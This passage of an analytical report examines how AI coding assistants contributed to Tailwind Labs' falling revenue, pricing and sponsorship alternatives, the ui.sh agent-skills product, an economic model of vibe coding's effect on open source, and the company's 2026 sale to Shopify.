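offbeatengineer's *The problem disappeared* (2026) describes the change from a customer's side. The writer had paid for Tailwind Plus and needed Catalyst because the components AI produced were "functional but messy". Then Claude got better, and the writer stopped using Catalyst. Tailwind Labs first showed Catalyst in December 2023, so this customer still found the paid product useful almost a year or more after revenue began to fall. The writer considers the lost traffic a symptom, and the real problem that AI now does what the product did.

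In 2023, AI could have hurt sales mainly by reducing visits, and even that is uncertain, because in spring 2025 Brian Casel still described Tailwind's traffic as rising. If he was right, lost visits explain little of the first two years of decline, and free components, the end of the upgrades and perhaps saturation would have caused most of it.

The early decline in sales shows that Tailwind Labs already had another problem, but not that AI was a minor cause of the total loss. Without AI, sales might have levelled off in 2024 at half their peak, or they might have kept falling.

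If AI was causing the decline, the decline should have sped up as AI grew stronger. Wathan's figures are too rough to show whether it did. In 2025 he had more than $1 million a year in salary obligations, or at least $83,000 a month, and his forecast implies a surplus of about $90,000 a month. Revenue at the end of the year was therefore at least $173,000 a month. If that minimum was 20% of the peak, monthly revenue had fallen by an average of $19,000 each month over three years, so the recent fall of $15,000 each month was slower than average. If it was 30%, the average fall was $11,000, and the decline had sped up. Later sales can't show which is right, because Wathan closed the paid products to new customers in September 2026.

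Any estimate of AI's share therefore needs some guesses. If AI caused three quarters of the fall in visits and between a quarter and three quarters of the fall in revenue per visit, it caused between 41% and 75% of the total decline, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without AI, revenue would have fallen by 61% if AI's share was at the low end of that range and by 33% if it was at the high end, instead of by 80%.

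Even in the low case, revenue would have been nearly twice as high without AI. The company was still profitable in January 2026, so with nearly twice the revenue, Wathan would have had no reason to lay off three engineers that month. AI could therefore have caused the layoffs even if it caused less than half of the decline.

Wathan's account became more cautious after January, and his later view fits the evidence better. His GitHub reply had blamed AI, and The Decoder attributed the loss to AI assistants alone. In a later interview on Startups for the Rest of Us, he said AI was "a big part of the story" but not necessarily all of it, and also named saturation and growing free competition. He told Stauffer he didn't know whether it was "quite as black and white" as the news coverage had made it.

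### Would subscriptions have helped?

Walling thought the company should have charged every year, though he agreed that monthly billing would have been a disaster. Customers would pay $399 at the start and could use the components forever, but to get updates they would have to pay again each year, either the same amount or perhaps $199. Revenue would have grown more slowly in the best years, but he expected it to level off afterwards instead of collapsing. One of his own businesses, which relied on one-time sales, had lost 90% of its revenue from one month to the next in the 2008 financial crisis.

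Wathan had assumed that a yearly price would have to be lower than the lifetime price, but Walling saw no reason for that. Wathan still expected fewer people to buy and many to cancel. He thought the company would have earned less in total, and that customers who switched to AI "would have cancelled anyways".

This argument depends mostly on the share of customers who renew. In the invented example below, a company sells 10,000 one-time licences a year for three years, then 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000 in the next three, all at $300 each. If it charges $300 a year instead, it gets 30% fewer new customers each year than it would with one-time licences, but some existing customers renew.

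| Year | One-time licence | Annual fee, 50% renew | Annual fee, 20% renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 million | $2.10 million | $2.10 million |
| 2 | $3.00 million | $3.15 million | $2.52 million |
| 3 | $3.00 million | $3.68 million | $2.60 million |
| 4 | $1.80 million | $3.10 million | $1.78 million |
| 5 | $1.20 million | $2.39 million | $1.20 million |
| 6 | $0.60 million | $1.61 million | $0.66 million |
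| Total | $12.60 million | $16.03 million | $10.86 million |

If half the customers renew, Walling is right, because the annual fee brings in more money in total and revenue falls 56% from its best year instead of 80%. Wathan is right if only a fifth renew, since the fee then brings in less in total and barely reduces the decline. The two pricing models earn about the same total when a third renew.

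AI could also lower the renewal rate partway through. If half the customers renew in the second and third years but only a fifth do from the fourth year on, the total is $12.8 million, about the same as with one-time licences, and revenue ends 82% below its best year. The customer who stopped using Catalyst might well have cancelled a subscription, but Tailwind Labs kept the money from the one-time licence.

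Hacker News commenters suggested selling each major version separately, as software companies did decades ago. A customer would buy version 1, get its fixes for free, and pay again only for version 2. This would avoid the automatic charge that puts off impulse buyers, but the company would have to make each new version worth buying. That would have been difficult in 2024, when the team spent nearly the whole year on the free framework.

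The commenters also discussed Build UI, a course business run by friends of Wathan's. He had persuaded them to switch to lifetime pricing, which was "an instant success" according to the notes to his 2023 podcast. A customer said that by January 2026 the product had seemed dead for at least a year. Another commenter replied that it would still be selling if its makers had kept adding material. A good launch under lifetime pricing therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting business, though the market for programming courses may also have shrunk.

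Walling has the better argument about charging teams yearly, and Wathan mostly agrees with him there. Businesses mind a yearly charge less than individuals do, and they need to give new employees access as others leave. Wathan's doubts about individual customers are reasonable, because many would have stopped paying once an assistant could build their pages. Still, an annual fee might have given the company more time to react.

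### Big customers, high salaries and the owners' profits

Critics also asked why a framework that large companies relied on earned so little from them. Walling recalled wanting to pay more than the $1,000 price for Sidekiq, a tool that runs background jobs, because so much of the software at one company depended on it. He expected companies that relied on Tailwind to buy yearly support packages from Tailwind Labs for some assurance that the framework would survive. When he asked whether Wathan should have sold such packages earlier, Wathan said, "we probably should have, honestly."

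Wathan had a fair reason for not selling more components to the largest users, who, he told Bragg, had their own designers. A Hacker News commenter added that some companies began designing in Figma, a program for drawing interfaces, so their designers would have had to redraw Tailwind's components before using them. Support contracts would have avoided this problem, because the companies already used the framework. The contracts would also have brought in money that didn't depend on documentation visits. The strongest criticism of how Wathan ran the company is that it missed these enterprise sales.

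The salaries drew more anger. In *We're hiring a Design Engineer + Staff Engineer*, Wathan offered $275,000 a year for each job at a six-person company he described as "independent and profitable". Go Make Things cited the figure as a reason not to feel too sorry for the engineers who lost their jobs. Wathan told Walling that he deliberately paid people more than they would probably get elsewhere, and that he was proud no one had ever had to ask for a raise.

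High pay brought forward the month when revenue would no longer cover costs, but it did not reduce revenue. Paying all four engineers half of $275,000 would have saved about $46,000 a month, enough to offset three months of revenue decline. The two new jobs cost the same amount, and the company filled them after revenue had been falling for about a year or more. Hiring was a worse mistake than the high pay, although Wathan believed at the time that sales had stopped falling.

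The owners had also taken out money that could have paid wages later. Wathan said the business had done extremely well for its founders and that he felt he had "basically gotten an exit", meaning the kind of payout owners normally get from selling a company. Joost imagined that the founders had decided they had enough and planned to run the company on their savings and a small amount of new sales. But Wathan said he had expected Tailwind's popularity to end and took profits while he could.

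If the owners had left $1 million in the business, it would have covered about eleven months of losses after costs overtook revenue, assuming monthly revenue kept falling by $15,000 each month. That is a long time to look for a new product. Wathan had ruled out putting personal money into the company, and added that doing so would have kept employees in jobs with no future when they could have been looking for better ones. This is a good argument against returning the money in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't keep a larger reserve in its best years, when Wathan already expected demand to fall.

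## Whether other open-source projects lose income the same way

Seventeen days after the layoffs, Koren and other economists published *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper with a mathematical model in which Tailwind Labs' problem spreads to open-source software in general. They use "vibe coding" to mean building software through an AI agent that chooses and combines packages (pieces of ready-made code such as Tailwind CSS), often without the person reading any documentation.

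They adapted the model from research on international trade, in which firms with better and worse products compete for customers. Koren explains why the comparison works in Learner's *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (2026), published in the Financial Times's weekend magazine. Open source may involve little money, he said, but "every developer wants their package to be popular".

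### How the model works

In the model, a developer has to build a package before knowing how good it will be, and then decides whether to share it. A public package needs documentation and maintenance, so sharing is worthwhile only if enough people will use it. The developer's reward for each user can be money, reputation or a better job.

As an invented example, suppose sharing a package costs $1,000 a year and each person who works with it directly is worth $2 to its developer. A package with 1,000 users brings in $2,000, so the developer shares it. If 700 of those users switch to agents and never see the project's website, the package brings in $600, and the developer stops sharing it. A package with 5,000 users would still bring in $3,000 if 70% of them switched, so its developer would keep sharing it.

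Users choose a package and then decide whether to work with it directly or through an agent. The share who choose an agent, *v*, depends on how productive agents are compared with direct use, which the model calls ζ (zeta):

**v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)**

The exponent θ (theta) measures how readily people switch between direct use and agents. Koren and colleagues set it at 3 or 4, based on experiments with AI coding assistants. If θ is 3, half of users choose agents when agents are as good as direct use, and 70% do when agents are a third better. A modest improvement in the tools can therefore move many people away from the documentation.

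Agents also make every package more useful. The benefit from a package of a given quality rises by this factor:

**ease of use = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)**

At 70% agent use, that is a gain of 49%. Developers gain too, because they build new software out of existing packages, and their costs fall by about 12%. But maintainers earn only from direct users:

**reward per user = old reward × (1 − v)**

The reward falls by 70%, far more than a 12% saving can make up for, so developers start fewer projects and share fewer of them. With fewer packages to build on, the next project also becomes harder to build.

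To find out whether users end up better or worse off, the model combines the quality of packages, their ease of use and their number:

**benefit to users = average quality × ease of use × (number of packages)^(1/σ)**

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one package can replace another. Koren and colleagues set it at about 1.5, which makes variety valuable, since a user who loses the right package cannot easily find a substitute. Their preferred values, with θ at 3, give these results:

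| Change from a world without agents | Only people who write packages use agents | 70% of all package use goes through agents |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

Most of the harm in the right-hand column comes from lost variety. Having 70% fewer packages to choose from cuts users' benefit by 55%, which outweighs the 49% gain from easier use. Average quality hardly changes, because with fewer competitors even a weaker package can attract enough users to be worth sharing.

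Koren and colleagues think the left-hand column describes the short run, when developers have agents but the people who use their packages still read documentation. Tailwind Labs had no such period, because the users of Tailwind CSS are developers themselves and were among the first to adopt AI coding assistants.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Koren and colleagues conclude that if all income depends on direct users, open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption". For as many new projects to start as before, the average reward per user can't fall by more than 11%. If 70% of use goes through agents, each of those users must bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Otherwise, 84% of maintainers' income must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as contracts with large companies.

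But users don't need every project to survive, because agents make the remaining packages more useful. By the same equations, users are as well off as before even if the average reward to maintainers falls by 45%. To keep the drop to 45%, someone who works through an agent has to bring in only about 35% as much as a direct user. Maintainers would still lose a lot of income, and fewer projects would start.

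The 36% loss also depends on how easily people can swap one package for another (σ). Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of this for open source, so they used 1.5, from a study of video games. If σ were 2.5, meaning packages were easier to swap, users would lose 9%. They expect packages to be harder to swap than games, which would make the loss larger than 36%.

The 70% figure for agent use is not a measurement either. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as a credit for co-writing a change, and estimated that 22% to 29% of them had adopted one. The study covers the tools' early months, and adoption has surely grown since. But a project can accept changes from an agent while its developers still read documentation, so even a current adoption figure would not be the *v* in the model. At 25% agent use, the model's loss to users is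 10%.

Koren and colleagues use Tailwind CSS only as an illustration, and none of its figures for downloads, traffic or revenue enter the model.

Wathan's figures provide a rough test of the model. If income followed direct contact, as it does in the model, revenue would have fallen by about 40%, as visits to the documentation did. It fell by nearly 80%. The model includes the discovery effect, in which an agent keeps users from seeing a paid product, but not the replacement effect, in which the agent makes a substitute for it. The model is therefore too optimistic for a company that sells components.

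### Does income depend on direct contact?

Long before AI, programmers rarely had direct contact with many of the packages they used. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 other packages, according to Learner, and its programmers cannot have chosen them all one by one. Most are there because another package requires them. cURL, a tool for transferring data over the internet, is an extreme case. Its maintainers estimate that its main component has been installed more than 20 billion times. Hardly any of the people who depend on it know that it exists, yet its creator, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full-time.

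Much of the money in open source also comes from organisations that already know what they are using. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' working time. They also cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of spending on open-source services in 2022. A bank that pays for support will not cancel its contract because its programmers ask an agent about the software. But these figures don't measure how much of a typical maintainer's income is safe, and small projects rarely have such customers.

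*Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a personal blog post rebutting *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, questions whether projects rely on contact with their users to survive. The objection holds for cURL but not for Tailwind Labs, which had no other way to reach most of its customers.

Direct contact with users can lead to income even when a project sells nothing. Learner once released a free tool that traces the path of a river downstream, and he credits its success with getting him his job at the Financial Times. If agents had used the tool without anyone knowing who made it, it could not have helped him in the same way.

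Learner describes the closest thing to a direct test, an experiment by Koren's group with six coding models. Packages that the models recommended often had large increases in downloads, but did not get the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Learner gives no figures for downloads or engagement. The result fits the economic model's central claim, though it concerns engagement rather than income.

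A gap between downloads and attention can have causes other than AI agents. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares frameworks for building AI agents and finds that Anthropic's software kit had 103.8 million downloads a month but only 3,300 GitHub stars, while MetaGPT had 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads. The paper attributes this to other packages installing Anthropic's kit automatically, and to researchers admiring and copying MetaGPT without using it in finished products. Similar causes could partly explain the gap between Tailwind's downloads and its Stack Overflow questions.

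Some projects now have more contact than they want. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, stopped accepting outside contributions in January 2026 because so much of the code was low-quality and AI-generated, according to Learner. The same month, Stenberg ended cURL's programme of paying outsiders who found security flaws, because of what he called an "explosion of AI slop reports". Koren and colleagues cite false security reports to cURL as an example of the low-quality work that their model predicts. But cURL's maintainers are losing time to unwanted contact, which is a different problem from that of Tailwind Labs, which lost income because contact disappeared.

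*Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) counts 49,148 users who could accept payments through GitHub's sponsorship programme in March 2026, more than three times as many as in June 2022. Some of them may receive nothing, so the count is weak evidence of how much they earn. It also doesn't show whether people joined because AI had reduced their other earnings.

The model's prediction that fewer packages will be shared is also hard to check so far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because most public projects have never mattered to anyone except their authors. By Koren's count, only about 8% of GitHub's 125 million repositories have ever received a star. A useful test would follow the packages people depend on and record whether someone still maintains them.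 None of these studies both does that and measures what the maintainers earn.

### Other component sellers and course makers

Rob Walling invests in small software companies through a fund called TinySeed, and he estimates that two to four of them sell components to developers. He said on Startups for the Rest of Us that AI was hitting them hard because people no longer think about buying a component "when AI can just go write all the code". The sample is small and he gave no revenue figures, but he knows these businesses as an investor, and the cause he describes is the replacement effect.

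Organisations report similar decisions about other kinds of software. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Respondents did not say how much money that saved or whether the replacements worked well. Over the same period, purchased software's share of investment in the United States rose. Sellers of small, simple products may be losing sales in a market that is still growing.

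Course makers have lost customers too. Josh Comeau, who has sold his own web-development courses since 2020, told Learner that enrolments in his new course were a third of those for earlier launches. Other teachers he knew reported similar declines. A course takes him about two years to make, so he has to judge now whether there will be an audience in late 2027. He said current sales would still justify the work, but "it's hard to know if you've hit a new floor or not". Wathan had mistaken a slow decline in his own revenue for a floor.

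Comeau had been selling courses for years, so many likely buyers probably already knew about him, which suggests weaker demand more than a loss of visitors. An agent can reduce demand without producing a rival course, by finishing the task that would have made someone want to learn. Comeau worries that these tools answer the question people ask without teaching them "what questions you should be asking".

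On Pragmatic AI, Wathan said that Laracasts, a video lesson site for programmers, was also struggling to get people excited about new features in Laravel, a framework for building web applications. This is his impression, not a statement from Laracasts. But he thought people were more eager than ever to learn how to work with AI. A teacher can change the subject of the next course, but one who has spent two years working on the old subject may switch too late.

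### When the use itself brings in money

Rich Harris created Svelte, a free framework for building websites, and the hosting company Vercel has employed him since 2021 to maintain it. His income depends on Vercel continuing to pay him, so he doesn't lose a sale when a developer asks an AI agent how Svelte works.

A hosting company may even gain from agents. If an agent builds a website and hosts it with the company, the website's owner becomes a customer without reading any documentation. Companies that sell tools to developers already compete to have AI assistants recommend their products. In RedMonk's *Why ChatGPT Recommends Your Competitor* (2026), the marketing consultant Adam DuVander discusses his research on which tools ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest, and why their suggestions often differ.

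Claude Code chose Tailwind CSS in most of Ong and Vikati's tests, which is the kind of result those companies want, but Tailwind Labs could not charge for it. When an assistant recommends a hosting service, the host may gain a customer who pays monthly, but Tailwind CSS is free to install.

How much hosting companies have gained is uncertain. RedMonk discusses how developers find tools but gives no revenue figures. Malo and colleagues also cite research that found more new applications in software marketplaces, but no matching rise in total use. A host that charges by traffic would earn very little from new applications that nobody visits.

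### What made Tailwind Labs unusually exposed

Malo and colleagues compare the price of software with the full cost of replacing it, which includes building, checking and maintaining the replacement, and the expected cost of failures. For a pricing page, almost all of those costs are small. A programmer whose time is worth $100 an hour might spend 15 minutes, or $25 worth of time, on a generated page instead of paying $149 for the Marketing pack. The programmer can usually check the page by looking at it in a browser, and a misaligned price card does little damage.

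Sidekiq, the tool for running background jobs, is much harder to replace in this way. Walling used it at Drip, his email-marketing company, and remembered needing its priority support when something went wrong on a Saturday. An agent could write a similar tool, but Drip would have had to trust that tool with its customers' emails and fix any weekend failures itself. The paid version of Sidekiq is also code, so selling code does not by itself make a business easy to replace. Buyers of components, however, risk little if the replacement is slightly worse.

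Tailwind Labs was also vulnerable because it found most of its customers through lookups that assistants could answer, and most of those customers were individuals who paid only once. The component sellers Walling funds have the same kind of product, but some also have yearly contracts with mid-sized companies, which give them longer-lasting income. Comeau has to find buyers for each new course, but a course is harder to generate than a pricing page. The funding for Svelte and cURL has none of these weaknesses, although cURL's maintainers have to read the reports that agents write.

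The businesses most like Tailwind Labs are small sellers of templates and components that rely on free documentation or tutorials to find individual buyers. A company that offers a free package and sells hosting may lose just as many documentation readers, but it can still charge people whose coding agents choose its product.

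## 2026: sponsors, a product for AI agents and the sale to Shopify

Two days after the layoffs, Logan Kilpatrick of Google AI Studio, a site for building software with Google's Gemini models, announced that his team would sponsor Tailwind CSS. *Google AI Studio is now sponsoring Tailwind CSS* (2026), a short news item from that day, called this "the boring, healthy kind of AI news". Vercel, which makes the page generator v0, joined the same week, and BetaKit later reported that multiple AI companies had become sponsors. Some of the money for Tailwind Labs' wages now came from companies whose tools had lost it visitors and customers.

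Individuals also helped. Rob Walling recalled on Startups for the Rest of Us that people in private chat groups had bought licences even though they didn't use the framework. They could buy a licence only once, while sponsors can pay every year. Wathan could accept the companies' money immediately because the partner programme had existed since 2025.

### How much the sponsors paid

It is unclear how much Google paid. A programmer who discussed the announcement online noted that the cheapest sponsorship cost $6,000 a year. The programmer counted 29 companies already sponsoring the framework, 16 of them at $60,000 a year, and put the total at $1.1 million. This outsider's estimate is surprisingly high for a company that had struggled to find sponsors, so some of the 29 may have joined that week or paid less than the list price.

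One sponsor paying $60,000 brings in about as much as 200 people buying all-access at $299. Tailwind Labs had needed thousands of small sales a year, but a few dozen sponsors could bring in a similar amount.

Wathan told Walling in early 2026 that company sponsorships alone covered expenses, "without us even worrying about the products". Expenses were much lower by then because he had laid off three engineers. Rehiring them at the pay the company had advertised in 2024 would have cost $750,000 to $900,000 a year, enough to require 13 to 15 more sponsors at $60,000 each.

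After the sale to Shopify, another programmer wrote online that sponsorships had passed $2 million a year within a couple of months of the layoffs. If both outside figures are right, the increase was about what the three engineers had cost. That doesn't mean Wathan could have kept them, because many of the new sponsors came in response to news of the layoffs, and some had not replied when he approached them earlier.

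### What a partner gets

Tailwind Labs' *Partners* promises sponsors exposure to "tens of millions of frontend developers" and direct access to the team, which can mean a Slack channel, a call or a prioritised bug fix. Resend, which sends email for software companies, values its place on the homepage because the visitors are the developers it wants to reach. Vercel values the Slack channel because it can resolve problems with the framework quickly there.

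Each partner can also have a page on the Tailwind CSS website. Shopify's page, written before the purchase, is ordinary advertising for its online shops and its checkout, including a claim that the checkout raises conversion by up to 50%. The people who read it have come to the site for something else, as they had when Tailwind Labs advertised its own templates.

Sponsorship therefore still depends on visitors, but it avoids some of the old funnel's problems. An experienced developer who already owns all-access has nothing left to buy from Tailwind Labs, but Resend may still want to reach that person. A visitor who makes pricing pages with AI may still need an email service. The discovery effect hurts sponsorship because fewer people see the site, but the replacement effect hurts it much less.

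If a homepage gets 500,000 visits a month (an invented figure), a sponsor paying $5,000 a month for a place on it pays $10 per thousand visits. If visits fall by 40% and the fee stays the same, that rises to almost $17. A sponsor that compares this with other advertising might ask for a lower fee or leave. The promise of "tens of millions" of developers is also hard to believe, because the site had about 10 million visitors a month in 2025, and many of them surely came back repeatedly.

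The value of direct access to the team doesn't depend on visits. A company that has built hundreds of pages with Tailwind CSS may pay to have a bug fixed this week instead of next month. But with only one engineer left besides the owners, Tailwind Labs could not have prioritized many partners' bugs at once.

AI could make this help easier to provide and less valuable. On Pragmatic AI, Wathan said that most changes to Tailwind CSS now add classes that follow an existing pattern. He could ask Claude Code for them from his phone and about ten minutes later get a finished change, written just as he would have written it. He suspected that AI could fix many bugs on its own. A small team can therefore maintain more than before, but a sponsor can also use AI to repair its own copy of the framework, which the MIT licence allows.

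### Why Wathan would not rely on sponsors

Wathan said sponsorship was in many ways "the best type of revenue", because sponsors expected only that his team would maintain and improve the framework. But he was wary of depending on something that felt like charity, and he expected companies to cut it first if they had to save money.

He also thought the news coverage had brought in some sponsors for the wrong reasons. Reporters were writing about people who had lost their jobs because of AI, and a company could look good by helping. Wathan was grateful, but he didn't know how long sponsors could justify staying after the attention passed. "I can't just like bet the business on that working," he said.

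Walling argued that the payments were not donations, because companies with thousands of lines of code that depend on Tailwind CSS want it to go on existing. His old company, Drip, had used an interface framework from Twitter that nobody was maintaining two years later. Wathan agreed that many companies see sponsorship this way and compared it to an insurance policy. He added that companies rarely pay without getting something in return, and that his partners were getting value from publicity and faster help.

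But this kind of insurance covers companies even if they don't pay. If one of 40 sponsors cancels, the other 39 still pay for the framework's maintenance, and the one that left can use every new version for free. A sponsor has a stronger reason to stay if it gets something that other users don't, such as the homepage placement or the Slack channel.

### ui.sh puts design advice into the agent

Wathan still wanted to sell a product people would buy for its own sake. His next one, ui.sh, was a subscription that made AI coding assistants better at designing interfaces. Tailwind Plus had lost customers to these assistants, and ui.sh was useful only to people who used them.

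The product consists of "skills", sets of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. ui.sh supplies the design guidance, and an AI company's model still writes the code. ui.sh's *Design* gives the example of a login page. The developer types "/design" and lists what the page needs, such as a password field with a button to show the password, and buttons for signing in with Google or GitHub. The agent reads the skill's rules on layout, colour, spacing and typography before it writes the page. It uses the project's existing components where it can, then checks the result at different screen sizes.

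Many of the rules steer the agent away from habits that make a page look AI-generated, such as purple colour schemes, text with colour gradients, and boxes around content that doesn't need them. Tailwind's own components may have helped to spread the purple. Wathan had joked in 2025 that AI-made pages were full of indigo because he had used it for every button in Tailwind UI.

Another skill, "/ideas", has the agent make several designs and shows them in the browser for the developer to choose from. This was a good answer to a problem Wathan had described in November 2025, when he doubted that people who weren't designers could describe a good page or correct a poor one. They may find it much easier to choose the best of several designs, such as three versions of a newsletter form.

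The first invitations went out around March 2026. At that stage the agent fetched the instructions from the company's MCP server, using a private token that identified the customer. Wathan warned in the launch announcement that the product was "uncomfortably early" and advised anyone who wanted a polished tool to wait a couple of months. Sahan, who makes a competing product, Tailkits UI, wrote in an early review, *ui.sh*, that the tool produced one modern style and worked best for new pages.

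A few months later, the company split ui.sh into separate skills that developers install on their own computers. The ui.sh *Changelog* explains that many customers had not known what to do with the original all-purpose command. The server was also one more thing that could fail. Because every skill had to work with every model, the company could not use abilities that only some models had, such as making images.

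Around the time of the sale to Shopify, ui.sh's *Agent skills for interface builders* listed nine skills. Several were for existing projects, which the first version had handled poorly. "/make-responsive" adapts a desktop page to phones, and "/componentize" breaks a long block of code into reusable parts. "/canonicalize-tailwind" tidies up class names without changing how the page looks. For example, it could replace "px-4 py-4" with "p-4", which sets the same space on all four sides.

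### Who would keep paying for ui.sh

A personal licence cost $120 a year, according to Sahan, and also covered businesses with less than $250,000 in annual revenue. Larger businesses paid $300 a year for several users. Companies that wanted to build ui.sh into their own product could negotiate the price of a third licence. This licence could have turned the makers of app builders, some of Tailwind Labs' strongest competitors, into customers.

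Tailwind Labs has not published sales figures for ui.sh. To pay one engineer $275,000 a year, the company would have needed about 2,300 personal subscribers or 920 business ones, before any other costs. It could have reached the personal figure if roughly one in nine of the 20,000 or so people who had already bought Tailwind UI subscribed, but they would have had to renew every year.

The available evidence of demand for ui.sh is a few comments that programmers posted online after the sale to Shopify. One had bought it in April and thought it was great "until the models just natively got much better". Another thought it was worth the price. A third had wanted to buy it but hesitated because there was no preview of even one skill. Some people paid and were satisfied, but these comments don't indicate how many.

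The first comment describes the product's biggest weakness. Customers pay for the difference between what a model designs by itself and what it designs with the instructions. That difference can shrink whenever the model improves, even if ui.sh doesn't get worse. Sahan had predicted that AI companies would build widely known design advice into their models. His own product competes with ui.sh, but the April customer's experience fit his prediction within months.

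Wathan also had to keep up with new models. Before the product went on sale, he complained on Pragmatic AI that a new model appeared every two weeks and behaved differently from the last, and he compared the work to walking around a pitch-black cave with his eyes closed. The company tested mostly with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and got the best results from Anthropic's Opus model. Subscribers were partly paying for this continual testing, which gave them a better reason to renew than a fixed set of files would.

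Moving the skills onto customers' computers made it easier for customers to stop paying. The company could have cut off access to its server when a subscription ended, but a developer who has installed the files can presumably keep using them. By the summer of 2026, ui.sh had much the same problem that put Wathan off subscriptions for Tailwind UI.

### The sale to Shopify

On 9 September 2026, Wathan announced that Tailwind Labs was joining Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online shops. BetaKit, whose majority owner is the family office of two former Shopify leaders, reported the deal as an acquisition that would bring the Tailwind team in-house. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the owners got a high price or mainly secured jobs for their team.

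Wathan's main reason was that Shopify would give Tailwind CSS a stable home, with people to maintain it for the millions who depend on it. He had also always wanted to develop the framework as part of a "real product", so that his team would face the same problems as the framework's users. Shopify has plenty of those problems, since merchants need attractive shops and a powerful screen for managing stock, and their customers need an easy checkout. Wathan was also interested in Shopify's experiments with "agentic commerce", in which AI agents help people shop.

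Tailwind CSS started as stylesheets for Wathan's own projects, and the company later sold designs for other people's applications. At Shopify, the team can test new features in an application that merchants use every day.

His other reasons were more personal. Starting a business had changed his life, and he believed in Shopify's aim of helping more people do the same. Shopify had also been one of the first large companies to use Tailwind CSS, both for its own software and for its customers' shops.

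Wathan did not mention the layoffs, falling revenue or AI's effect on sales, though BetaKit recounts them as background. These problems may have contributed to the sale, since Wathan doubted that sponsors would stay and Shopify could offer steadier funding. But by his account, sponsors were covering the company's expenses earlier that year. If they still were in September, the company was not about to run out of money when he sold it.

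### What changed for users and customers

Nothing changed that day for users of the free framework, and Wathan promised that Tailwind CSS and the company's other open-source projects would always be MIT-licensed and that his team would continue to lead them.

The MIT licence protects users even if Shopify later breaks the promise. A project's owner can usually put new versions under stricter terms, but people who have an MIT-licensed version can keep using it or develop it further under another name, which programmers call a fork. The licence does not oblige anyone to fix bugs, so users of a fork would have to find new maintainers and a way to pay them.

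Tailwind Labs stopped accepting new customers for its paid products, Tailwind Plus and ui.sh, and Wathan wrote that the company would no longer try to grow a business around the framework. Existing customers keep their access, but he did not say whether ui.sh subscribers will have to keep paying or whether existing customers will get new components. All-access buyers had paid for future additions too.

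Closing the shop ended the conflict that had made Wathan delay the llms.txt file. The team has nothing left to sell to new customers, so it loses no template sales when an agent reads the documentation for someone. Its only remaining reason to want human visitors is the sponsors' advertisements.

On 24 November, eleven weeks after the sale to Shopify was announced, Tailwind Labs was still offering partnerships to sponsors on a page where it told companies that Tailwind CSS "isn't owned by a big tech company". The page also included a quote from a Shopify product director, who called supporting the small team "an easy call". Perhaps nobody had updated the text, but it was misleading by then.

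The sale weakens some of the reasons for sponsoring. Companies that paid to keep the framework alive can now expect Shopify to do that, and a competitor of Shopify may not want to help fund the work of Shopify's employees. However, Resend can still reach developers on the homepage, and Vercel could still benefit from help with a difficult bug. Partners that mainly wanted to support a small independent team are the most likely to leave.

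### Reactions to the new owner

The programming podcast Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026) called the sale good news for everyone, because the team would no longer have to worry about money and the framework would stay free. Realmac Software's website builder, Elements, uses Tailwind CSS. In the thread *Tailwind has been acquired by Shopify* on the company's forum, one person was more cautious and thought the announcement raised more questions than it answered. They hoped for long-term support, and reassured customers that Elements could add another framework if a better one came along.

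One ui.sh customer commented online that Tailwind CSS had found an owner that AI was unlikely to hurt. If AI helps more people open online shops, Shopify gets more customers, and it earns money from them whether or not anyone reads the framework's documentation. Another commenter thought Shopify was doomed too. The first view is more convincing for now, since a shop still needs to take payments and track stock after an agent has designed its pages.

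### What could end Shopify's support

Shopify already relied on Tailwind CSS throughout the company. It now gets the people who know the framework best, and it can ask them to work on what its own developers need. Five employees at $275,000 each would cost about $1.4 million a year, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue, and Shopify can justify that without selling templates.

But Shopify would have less reason to pay them if it stopped using Tailwind CSS. *Native is now the future of mobile at Shopify* (Shopify, 2026) describes a similar change to the company's mobile apps. Shopify had been using React Native, a framework that lets programmers build an iPhone app and an Android app largely from the same code. It is now going back to separate apps, written in Swift for iPhones and Kotlin for Android, because coding agents have changed the cost of building an app twice.

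The same reasoning could eventually apply to Tailwind CSS. Utility classes spare developers from inventing names and switching between files, which matters less if an agent writes the code. The risk is probably small for the next few years, because models already write Tailwind CSS readily and Shopify would have to rebuild many pages to replace it. If Shopify did drop it, the framework would be in a worse position than React Native, which Meta created and still supports.

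Other companies have bought open-source teams for similar reasons. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a free tool for running JavaScript programs. Claude Code depended on Bun, which had investors' money but no revenue. Like Shopify, Anthropic could offer the software for free and earn money from a product that used it.

Vercel's purchase of NuxtLabs in July 2025 is a closer match. NuxtLabs maintained Nuxt, a free framework for building websites, and sold a component library called Nuxt UI Pro that used Tailwind CSS. After the purchase, the team made the paid components free. Shopify could do the same with Tailwind Plus, but so far new developers can't get the full library, even by paying.
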